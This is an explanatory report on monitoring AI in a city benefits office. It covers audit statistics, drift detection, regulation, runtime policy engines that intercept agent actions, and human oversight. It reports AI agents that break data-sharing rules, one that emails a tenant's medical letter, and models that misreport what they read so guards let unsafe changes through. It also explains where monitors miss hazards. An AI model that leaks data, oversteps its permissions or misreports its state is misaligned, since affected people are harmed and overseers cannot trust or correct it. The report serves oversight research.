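All of these tests of accuracy need labelled cases, and the number depends on how small a decline the city wants to detect. Take a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. It has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of the stated size. If the old error rate is *p*₀ and the new one *p*₁, the required number of labelled cases is approximately

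*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. For a rise from 5 to 7 percent, the expression in the outer brackets is (0.358 + 0.215) ÷ 0.02, or about 28.7, and its square is about 820.

| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases needed | Total needed if a subgroup is 5% of a random sample |
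|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 5% to 7% | 820 | 16,400 |
| 5% to 6% | 3,120 | 62,400 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many labelled cases. The calculation also assumes that the city knows the old rate exactly. If the city has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 1,740 labelled cases from each period.

The last column shows how hard it is to monitor fairness with a random sample. To notice that errors among seasonal workers have risen from 5 to 7 percent, the city would have to establish the truth in 16,400 randomly chosen cases, about a sixth of a year's applications. Sampling seasonal workers directly would take only 820 cases, but the city can do that only if it records which applicants are seasonal workers. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that the attributes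 that define an important subgroup are often unmeasured or unidentified. In that case, nobody can draw the smaller sample or see that the group is growing.

### Late, missing and distorted outcomes

Labels also arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The outcome was usually known within one to three days for a system that predicted whether patients would deteriorate, but took two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnoses in outpatient clinics.

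Delay can also bias the measured error rate, because easy cases tend to close first. If investigators settle simple files in a week and complicated ones in three months, most of last month's labels belong to simple files, and the error rate looks lower than it is. The city can reduce this bias by comparing cases of the same age, for example all February applications and all March applications, each as they stood after eight weeks.

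Other outcomes are never observed. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If its model becomes too harsh on people with short credit histories, the repayment figures may even improve, because the bank now lends only to the safest of them. The benefits office instead lacks outcomes for the claims it approves without examination, so its investigators' figures would show a rise in wrongful flags but not a rise in wrongful approvals.

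The third difficulty is that people act on warnings. Suppose a hospital system correctly flags 100 patients as at risk, 40 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and halve the risk, so 20 deteriorate. The records then show 80 apparent false alarms instead of 60, and better treatment would make the system look even less accurate. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will rate similar patients as fairly safe. Dolin and colleagues give an example of this feedback loop in which extra care prevents readmissions and the model then rates the patients as low-risk.

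The same thing can happen in the city. A caseworker who sees a flag may phone the applicant, who corrects the income figure. The final file then shows a valid claim, and the flag seems baseless. To judge the flag fairly, the city has to record that the call took place and what the form contained before it.

### Whether drift alarms track a real loss of accuracy

If tests on inputs or outputs reliably warned of falling accuracy, the city could avoid much of this cost. The evidence is mixed.

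*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), the largest hospital study here, is partly encouraging. It used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The researchers trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks and simulated its deployment on later data. Their detector compared the model's outputs for old and new patients, so it needed no outcome data. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

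The detector raised alarms when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). Accuracy fell in several patient groups. The AUROC dropped by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and, after the change in BNP testing, by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test, for troponin. It also found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but it did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used a rolling 14-day window.

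Drift alarms did not always coincide with a clear loss of accuracy. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07 while another measure of accuracy fell by 0.26. The team also chose to test changes that it thought might be harmful, so the study gives little idea of how often an alarm in routine use would be worth investigating. The article reports that retraining after drift alarms raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that the unaltered model scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance.

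The detector used MMD, the same test that detected almost nothing in Singh's simulation. Subasri and colleagues applied it to the model's outputs, while Singh applied it to the raw inputs with default settings. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a test's name about how well a monitoring product will work.

Kopanitsa's study is valuable because the systems were in real use and nobody changed the models or their cut-offs. It also measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are as spread out as they should be, and below 1 when high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. Each cell in the table gives the value before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

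| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk prediction from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months, while the ranking of patients hardly changed. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. In the system based on scans, however, the AUROC also dropped early.

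The share of missing inputs was clearly associated with the loss of calibration in all four systems, and delays in the data were in three. Changes in patients' demographics had no clear association in any of them. Missing inputs and delays are easy to track and need no labels. In the city, the equivalents would be unread payslips and outdated register entries, and a monitor that looked only at applicants' ages and household types might miss a loss of calibration entirely. The study can't establish that missing data caused the decline. Missing data and miscalibration both grew over time, so some of the association may reflect a shared trend, although the pooled analysis adjusted for time. If the analysis used monthly figures throughout, each system contributed only about two dozen data points.

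There is less reason for optimism about language models, which the city uses to read documents. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined whether signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers would have warned of falling accuracy in long dialogues. In 30 dialogues of 100 turns each with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, a measure of consistency fell slowly from 0.79 to 0.64, long after most of the accuracy had been lost. No candidate warning signal passed the study's tests. Reading one benefit form is a different task from holding a long conversation, so the result may not apply to the city's system, but the city still has no grounds to assume that consistent output is accurate.

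Even a correct drift alarm can lead to a bad response. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn continuously from incoming data. In 12 of 29 set-ups, more correct alarms went with higher error, and in only two with lower error. This is only a correlation, and it depended a lot on how the researchers decided which alarms counted as correct. A plausible explanation is that repeatedly restarting a model discards useful learning. The city would do better to respond to a drift alarm by checking some files than by automatically retraining the model.

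### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, including many AI tools. Dolin and colleagues say the FDA's guidance on software as a medical device emphasises prospective, statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. Practice seems to lag well behind this guidance, since a 2024 review they cite found that only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans they did not publish.

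Banks have a longer tradition of checking models against results. From 2011, the main US text was guidance that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms the replacement and rescinds the OCC's older guidance on credit scoring models.

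The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what really happened, and ongoing monitoring of whether the model performs as expected when clients, products, data or markets change. If results stay outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

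The guidance is weaker than this summary suggests. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so wrongly refusing a borrower matters mainly if the bank loses money. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so if the benefits system belonged to a bank, the guidance would cover the scoring formula but not the language model that reads the payslips. The OCC has announced a request for information on banks' use of AI. In November 2026 Newsroom America reported a new OCC framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence" and described it as a resource for examiners, not new expectations.

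### Random audits and estimates without labels

A city treasurer could object that all this is unaffordable. An audit of 100 files a week comes to 5,200 a year, about half as many as the 10,000 files investigators already examine. At two hours a file, the audit would need about six full-time staff.

But the city can learn things from a random sample that it can't learn in any other way, and the sample doesn't have to be large to be useful. Because the auditors choose files by chance, the sample includes approvals that nobody questioned. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* similarly proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has cleared as normal on its own. It argues that reports of harm are an inadequate substitute, because users report few incidents with medical devices.

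Suppose the city audits 820 of the approved files and finds that 41, or 5 percent, were wrong. The true rate is then probably between 3.5 and 6.5 percent. That is too imprecise to rank caseworkers, but good enough to tell a tolerable problem from a serious one. (An audit can also help to estimate the share of failures that a monitor catches, though rare failures need larger samples.)

Auditors also make mistakes. If they misjudge 2 percent of files, a true error rate of 5 percent appears as 6.8 percent. The city can still detect a change in the system's error rate as long as the auditors' own rate stays constant, but a new team with stricter habits could set off an alarm even if the system had not changed. Auditors should work without seeing the system's recommendation, since otherwise they may simply agree with it. An audit of a refused loan cannot show whether the applicant would have repaid.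 To find out, a bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

Estimation without labels takes less work, but it relies on assumptions that can fail when monitoring is most needed. One method, black box shift estimation, uses error rates from earlier tests to estimate how the population has changed. In the city's tests, the system flagged 75 percent of applicants who were not entitled and about 2.8 percent of those who were. If the share of applicants flagged now rises from 10 to 12 percent, the method's estimate of the share who are not entitled rises from 10 to 12.8 percent. But the fault in the register produces the same 12 percent with no change in the applicants. The method assumes that the system's error rates have stayed the same, which is what the city wants to check.

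Substitute labels have a similar weakness. Hospitals use billing codes instead of diagnoses, or 30-day readmission instead of 90-day, and Dolin and colleagues warn that such proxies can be noisy and can degrade over time. They also suggest labelling the cases the model is least certain about, since models often do badly on them. This reduces the labelling work but may miss confident mistakes such as the cleaner's flag, whose score was well above the cut-off.

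A sensible city would use the easily collected signals every day to decide where to look, and a small random audit to find out whether anything is wrong. Even this combination is slow. With 100 files a week, the CUSUM alarm takes about seven weeks to detect a rise from 5 to 7 percent, and if each audit takes as long as the cleaner's investigation did, that adds another seven weeks. In those fourteen weeks, the faulty register would lead the system to flag about 540 more people who were entitled to their money.

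## The case for checking each action before it takes effect

A fourteen-week wait for a correction is bad enough when a caseworker still signs off each decision. Suppose the city now has an AI agent collect missing evidence. The agent opens files, writes to employers and landlords, updates claims and releases payments, and it finishes most claims in under a minute. One morning it sends a tenant's medical letter to her landlord. An auditor who reads the log that afternoon can see exactly what happened, but the landlord has already read the letter.

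Researchers who work on agents therefore want a monitor that can stop an action as well as record it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message comes too late. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agents' actions, only 6 clearly showed where any checkpoint was placed, and 2 clearly showed a means of recovery. Developers may have controls they do not publish, so these counts are better evidence of priorities than of which controls the systems have.

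Evidence in a log also helps only if someone acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half the errors began within the first 18 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Resetting the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again. Most of these tasks were research questions, where mistakes do little harm. In tasks where agents send payments or emails, a reset would also fail to undo anything already sent.

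### A score for every proposed action

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the idea its most general form. Before each step, software outside the agent, which they call the policy engine, intercepts the proposed action and applies a set of policies to it. Each policy is a function:

policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation) → probability of a violation, from 0 to 1

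The score for each action depends on three inputs. The first is the agent's identity, registered purpose and owner, and the second is its execution path so far. The third is facts that no single agent's path contains, such as that another agent has read an informant's name in a fraud case and must not exchange data with the agent that handles housing claims. The same inputs must always give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

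The engine combines the scores into the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

If one policy returns 0.75 and another 0.10, the result is 1 − 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.775. The engine then allows the action, pauses it to ask a person or remind the agent, or blocks it and ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation sets.

The organisation sets those thresholds to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping total expected violations across all its agents within a budget. With a budget of 0.1 and 50 tasks in progress, the average score per task can be at most 0.002. The aim has to include useful work because an engine that blocked every action would meet any budget.

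Two details of this scheme need correcting. The budget counts only the score at the last step of each task. If the agent emails the landlord and then files a note, a policy about outgoing messages scores the note at 0, so the email's score never counts. Using the highest score among the actions that went ahead would fix this. The formula for *v* also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 combine to 0.40, enough to pause an action that no single policy would have paused. Kaptein and colleagues warn about this build-up. If all ten respond to the same fact, the true probability may be close to 0.05.

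The engine can only stop actions that pass through it. A city that rents an agent from a supplier may receive only logs, which let it detect violations but not prevent them. To be able to intercept the agent's actions, the city would have to secure that access in the contract.

### Two permitted steps and a forbidden sequence

The paper's central example is an agent allowed to read a confidential database and send external email. Neither action is suspicious alone, but an email sent after the read may carry confidential data out of the organisation. To address this, one sample policy labels data by sensitivity and scores each action the agent proposes. The score for an external message is the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read so far, divided by the top of the scale. Any other action scores 0.

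In the city, on a scale from 0 to 4 and with a pause at 0.5, the agent's morning looks like this:

| Proposed action | Highest sensitivity read before it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tenancy agreement (sensitivity 1) | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Read the medical letter (sensitivity 3) | 1 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Email the landlord | 3 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | Pauses for approval |

If the agent had not read the medical letter, the same email would have scored 0.25 and been sent. The policy depends on what the agent has read and not on what it has written, so once the agent has read the letter, the policy would also pause a harmless message that only asks the landlord to confirm the rent.

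The usual safeguards handle this case less well. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never share medical data", only makes the email less likely. Access rights can stop it, but only by taking away the agent's access to email or to medical letters, and it needs both for legitimate work. A content filter can find a diagnosis code but may miss a plain sentence about the tenant's health. A caseworker who approves each email could make the best judgment, provided the request shows which files the agent has opened. Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as something a policy should require only in some cases, because a person who sees only the draft email has little information to judge by.

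Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, measured several of these options on similar cases. They wrote 120 office tasks. In half of them, the agent would break a company rule if it did what the user asked. In one of these risky tasks, the agent reads a partner overview and then an internal financial report, and the user asks it to send a summary of both to an outside contact. The files carried no confidentiality labels that the agent could read. Five models violated the rules in 95 percent of the risky tasks. With general rules in the prompt, the figure fell to 41 percent, but it ranged from 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 percent for GPT-5.4 nano.

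The researchers then ran two checkers over the first set of runs. A simple content filter, based on keywords and amounts of money, caught 40 percent of the violations. A checker with access to the hidden labels and the agent's reading history caught 88 percent, and wrongly stopped or queried 5 of 295 harmless runs. Each check took less than a millisecond. The comparison favours the second checker, because its designers also wrote the tasks and gave it complete and correct labels, which few organisations have. The prompt in the first condition also told the models to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions.

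### The signals such a check needs

A path policy can be no better than the facts it receives. For the email to the landlord, the engine would need the following signals.

| Signal | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Evidence agent 3.1, with a fingerprint of its instructions and tools | Reveals an unapproved change to the agent |
| Delegated authority | Caseworker 208 → planning agent → evidence agent, valid until 17:00 | Shows on whose behalf it acts, and within what limits |
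| Tool call with arguments | Send email; recipient, text, attachments | Separates a rent query from a disclosure |
| Data touched | Tenancy agreement (1), medical letter (3) | Supplies the path |
| Verdict and policy version | Score 0.75, paused, rule set 14 | Allows someone to check the decision against the rules of that day |
| Effect observed | Mail server reports no message sent | Confirms that the pause worked |

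Under Tallam's rule, each link passes on only part of its own powers. If a caseworker may not release payments, no agent acting for that caseworker can release them either, whatever the agent's own settings allow. Each power also has an expiry time.

The policy version matters because a finished action looks the same whether the engine approved it or somebody had switched the engine off. Kainan and Hershman (2026) make this point in *Agentic process evidence* about software development, where a completed code change does not show that any policy was in force when an agent wrote it. They therefore propose recording the versions of the agent and of the software that runs it, every tool call with its result, the policies that applied, and an accountable owner. They have not reported how this record performs in use.

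The signals should also come from the surrounding software, not from the agent's own account. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that compared a record's current version number with the number the model reported having read. One small model misreported the number in 44 percent of its proposals. Across three models, the guard let unsafe changes through in 4.9 percent of decisions because the misreported number happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the version itself, no unsafe changes got through.

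### What experiments have measured

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment, so the evidence that such checks work has to come from narrower systems. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule applies whenever a household robot is about to pour a liquid. The robot must stop unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant.

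Rules of this kind cut the share of hazardous tasks completed to zero in all ten categories tested, from as high as 79 percent in one category. The robot also completed fewer harmless tasks, 54.3 percent instead of 58.6 percent. On 750 prompts that asked a coding agent to do something risky, the rules caught more than 90 percent of the unsafe programs. Evaluating a rule took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they tested, so the zero rates show that rules can reliably stop known dangers, but not whether they can stop unknown ones.

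*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) retested AgentSpec with four models on a different set of 207 tasks in airline service, online retail and office software. The paper's own system, also called Soteria, makes the agent write a plan first. An automatic prover checks the plan against the rules, and a monitor then checks each tool call in light of the steps already taken. For example, one airline rule lets the agent cancel a booking only after confirming that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look up a permitted next step in the plan.

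The table gives averages over five runs of the 50 airline tasks with the model GPT-5.4-mini.

| Guard | Violations per run | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 35.2% |
| A second language model as judge | 21.2 | 37.6% |
| AgentSpec | 4.4 | 48.0% |
| Soteria | 0 | 50.8% |

Written rules did far better here than a second model's judgment. The difference in completed tasks between AgentSpec and Soteria is too small to show much. AgentSpec's results also varied with the model behind the agent. In single runs on the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced violations only from 28 to 21.

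Soteria's count of zero violations shows only that the monitor did what its rules required, because the researchers counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforced. It does not show that the rules captured the airline's policy, and while going through the results the team found rules that it had encoded wrongly or left out. Writing and checking the 24 to 41 formulas for each set of tasks took a few hours. A benefits code with decades of amendments would take much longer.

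The checks themselves add little delay. Zheng and colleagues measured median delays of 0.1 to 0.7 milliseconds on a real database, and Tallam's prototype reached its decisions in microseconds. Soteria's planning is slower. With GPT-5.4-mini, it typically added half a second to each conversation turn and about eight seconds in the slowest 1 percent of turns, and the cost per airline task rose from 3 cents to 12.5 cents. A few seconds don't matter to someone waiting weeks for housing support, but a pause for human approval could last days.

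### Harm from blocking

In a benefits office, stopping an action can cause harm. The cleaner lost her rent money because of a hold, and a monitor that wrongly blocks a payment would do the same to someone else.

Zheng and colleagues show that what a guard checks affects how many safe actions it blocks. They had another program alter a record after an agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. Some alterations made the action unsafe, such as an investigator's finding that a claim was invalid. Others were harmless, such as a corrected phone number. The first guard blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, so it stopped every action in the harmless cases. The second blocked the action if anything in the record had changed, and stopped 80 percent of the actions in those cases. The third checked only the facts that made the action safe, and stopped none of them. All three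 guards prevented every unsafe write that the rules covered, so the extra blocks by the first two added no safety.

Other tests give very different rates. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports wrongful stops in 4 of 250 harmless runs, or 1.6 percent. All four resulted from cautious wording in the agent's plan, such as a note to verify the user's permission first. Zheng and colleagues cite a test in which generic monitors raised alarms in 29 percent of harmless runs.

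Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes, because violations are rare in ordinary work. But half the tasks in Wu and Gong's test were risky. Suppose the city's agent sends 100,000 outside messages a year and 100 of them would break a rule. A checker with the same error rates as in the test would stop 88 of those and about 1,700 harmless ones, so only about one stop in twenty would be correct.

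Blocking an action can also leave the agent unable to finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that preventing individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the whole task ends safely. In He and colleagues' retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 54 percent without a guard, 45 percent with AgentSpec, and 90 percent with Soteria, which gave it a fallback plan. On 43 office tasks, however, the same model completed 13 without a guard, most of them with violations, and only 8 with Soteria. Their claim that safety and usefulness need no trade-off is too strong given that result.

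Blocking an action sometimes helps the agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which a check raised the success rate by stopping the agent from silently corrupting a record it needed later. AgentSpec also raised the number of airline tasks completed with GPT-5.4-mini.

Much of the harm depends on the response to an alarm. Tallam lists six responses beyond allowing or refusing an action: pausing it, passing it to a person, narrowing the agent's powers, modifying the action, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling it back. For the landlord's email, the engine could remove the medical letter and send the rent query, so the claim would not have to wait.

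The city also needs a plan for when the engine fails. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking all agents the only acceptable response where regulation demands guarantees. That is reasonable for outgoing medical data, but blocking every action would stop work on about 400 applications a day. Caseworkers should therefore be able to take over and process payments by hand.

### Violations that nobody foresaw

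The most serious limit on this approach is that a checker can miss hazards its rules don't cover. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their most precise guard had no rule for, and it missed all five. In Wu and Gong's test, 24 of the checker's 37 misses came from situations that its rules did not quite cover. A rule that each payment reference may count only once towards income would have prevented the cleaner's hold within milliseconds, but before her case nobody at the city had a reason to write it.

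Letting a language model write the rules does not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, a tenth of their risky coding examples, and the rules it wrote caught 87 percent of the rest. Some of the failures arose because the rules protected only the files named in the examples o1 was given. The model also wrote a rule that was too broad, banning the household robot from pouring anything, even water for houseplants.

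Broader rules offer partial protection. If one rule pauses every outside message after the agent has read a medical letter, the city does not have to foresee each way the letter might leak. The city can also require a caseworker to open the payslips before any hold begins, which would have given the cleaner a fair chance whatever the source of the error. Such rules produce more wrongful pauses, which are easiest to justify where the action is hard to undo. The city still depends on audits and complaints to find the remaining errors and learn which rule to write next.

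### Uncalibrated scores and too many approvals

Nobody can yet show that the scores in Kaptein and colleagues' scheme match real frequencies. The researchers call calibration the central open problem, since it requires many execution paths on which people have marked the true violations. In the engine built by Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, the scores only indicate how serious a concern is. A budget of 0.1 expected violations has no clear meaning if the scores are not probabilities. The agent's own confidence is no substitute for calibrated scores. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the models put 87 percent of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, and their confidence predicted which actions were safe hardly better than chance.

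This objection weakens the case for the budget more than the case for the check. Kaptein and colleagues point out that most useful policies are yes-or-no rules about the path, such as requiring that an approval has taken place. A city can enforce those without estimating probabilities. For policies that use graded scores, they recommend first running each new one without letting it stop anything, so staff can see which actions it would have blocked.

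Staff time also limits how many actions people can approve. Having a caseworker approve all 100,000 outside messages, at three minutes each, would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. Shi and DiFranzo add that constant requests lead people to approve out of habit. If a path policy required approval only for messages that followed a confidential read, and one in fifty did, 2,000 requests would remain. Caseworkers could then spend fifteen minutes on each, enough to open the files, and the work would take 500 hours a year.

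## The case for monitoring the people who oversee the system

Fifteen minutes is long enough to read a file properly, but the cleaner's caseworker spent forty seconds on hers and missed the mismatch between her payslips and the register. His review was the city's main protection against a wrong flag, and a log of the system's lookups and scores would not show that the review had failed.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that the last safeguard is usually a person, so a record of the machine alone omits the control on which the organisation relies most. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a count of completed reviews does not show that it works. They worry most about an "illusion of human control", in which an organisation makes someone responsible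 for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Sterz and colleagues on the four things an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which an exhausted person lacks), and the intention to do the job well. The city can collect evidence on each by checking whether a caseworker may release a payment without a manager's permission, whether his screen shows each line of the register extract or only the total, how long he has worked without a break, and whether his targets reward speed. If the screen showed only the total of €3,800, even a more diligent caseworker would have had trouble finding the duplicate line.

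### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

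Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the full text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
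- stop it safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Benefits screening has no such rule. As Kainan and Hershman note, Article 14 starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027, the same day as the logging duties.

The article requires the provider to make oversight possible, but it sets no standard for what share of errors an overseer must catch or how long a review should take. The logging rules add little, since they require the names of the people who verified a result only for biometric identification. The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied logged which customer organisation had used its product, but not which person. Recording the individual would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted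 with data privacy.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still provide no evidence that effective oversight was possible. Even a well-structured record is only one piece of evidence that a provider has complied with Article 14.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output without thinking, or more than is justified. It can lead a caseworker to accept a wrong flag even though the payslips contradict it, or to miss a problem because the system recommended approval without flagging it.

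Even a diligent caseworker can make either mistake. If 95 percent of recommendations are right and a careful check takes 15 minutes, a caseworker who checks everything finds about one error every five hours. With applicants waiting, he may reasonably think his time is better spent on something else.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how this can happen. An AI reviewer that overrated a draft's author let more errors through, entirely because it checked less. For a given amount of checking, it was no more willing to accept a fault. Because the reviewer was a model told the cost of checking in its instructions, the result illustrates a mechanism and doesn't measure human behaviour. It still suggests that the effort people put into a review is worth recording.

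Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. For a sample of files, the city could ask caseworkers to enter a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. Comparing provisional and final decisions would show how often caseworkers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, and an audit of those files would show whether the changes were improvements.

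### A log of the work between person and machine

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a minimum record of how people and an AI system share a task. It argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. The proposed schema has six elements. One of the paper's two examples is the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

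In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same website with the airline's policy, which allowed no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and then applied for the discount, but the airline refused. It later argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. In 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

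The table applies the six elements to that case and to the cleaner's.

| Element | Air Canada | The cleaner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The chatbot answered alone; staff became involved when Moffatt sought a refund | From the system to the caseworker at 11:15:00, then to the payment software |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: a help tool. Observed: a source of advice on which a customer spent money | Declared: it recommends. Observed: it decides, if caseworkers accept everything |
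| Oversight checkpoints | No staff check before the answer reached the customer | One review of 40 seconds |
| Repair episodes (attempts to correct a misunderstanding) | An employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still refused the refund | An investigator found the duplicate after seven weeks |
| Grounding signals (signs that person and system are working from the same facts) | The answer contradicted the linked page | The caseworker never opened the payslips |
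| Owner of the final decision | Air Canada, as the tribunal confirmed | Caseworker 208 |

The tribunal did not need such a log, because Moffatt had a screenshot and the argument was mostly about who was responsible. The log would have been more useful to Air Canada, which could have routinely compared the chatbot's answers with its policy pages and found the contradiction before a customer relied on it. The paper's other example is an invented hiring process, so there is no evidence yet that organisations with this log catch more failures.

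Other schemas record some of the same information. The one in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a record of human overrides as evidence of independent judgment. But a caseworker agrees with the system in most decisions, and a list of overrides can't show whether he thought about the cases where he agreed.

### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that people reject, is easy to calculate but almost impossible to interpret on its own. Two hypothetical offices each handle 100,000 applications a year and have an override rate of 2 percent.

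| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Overrides | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 2,000 | 500 |
| Overrides that created an error | 0 | 1,500 |
| Recall (share of wrong recommendations caught) | 100% | 10% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 6,000 |

Office A has an excellent system and attentive reviewers. In Office B, reviewers approve almost everything, and their few overrides are mostly mistakes. Office B would make 1,000 fewer wrong decisions without the review.

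If *e* is the system's error rate, *r* the reviewers' recall and *f* the share of correct recommendations they wrongly reject, then

override rate = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For Office B this is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.0158, or 0.02. One known number cannot determine three unknown ones, so the offices need more data. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when more than half of the overrides are right. (An office may accept a lower share if wrongly refusing someone does more harm than wrongly paying them.)

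Checking how overrides turned out shows what share of them were correct. To estimate recall, the share of the system's errors that caseworkers catch, the office needs cases with known errors, either from a random audit of accepted recommendations or from planted cases. A supervisor can then compare the results with review times and the documents each caseworker opened. Review time alone is weak evidence, since a caseworker may have taken a break with the file open, so it is useful mainly for choosing which files to audit. Timing individual caseworkers is also a form of staff surveillance and needs its own limits.

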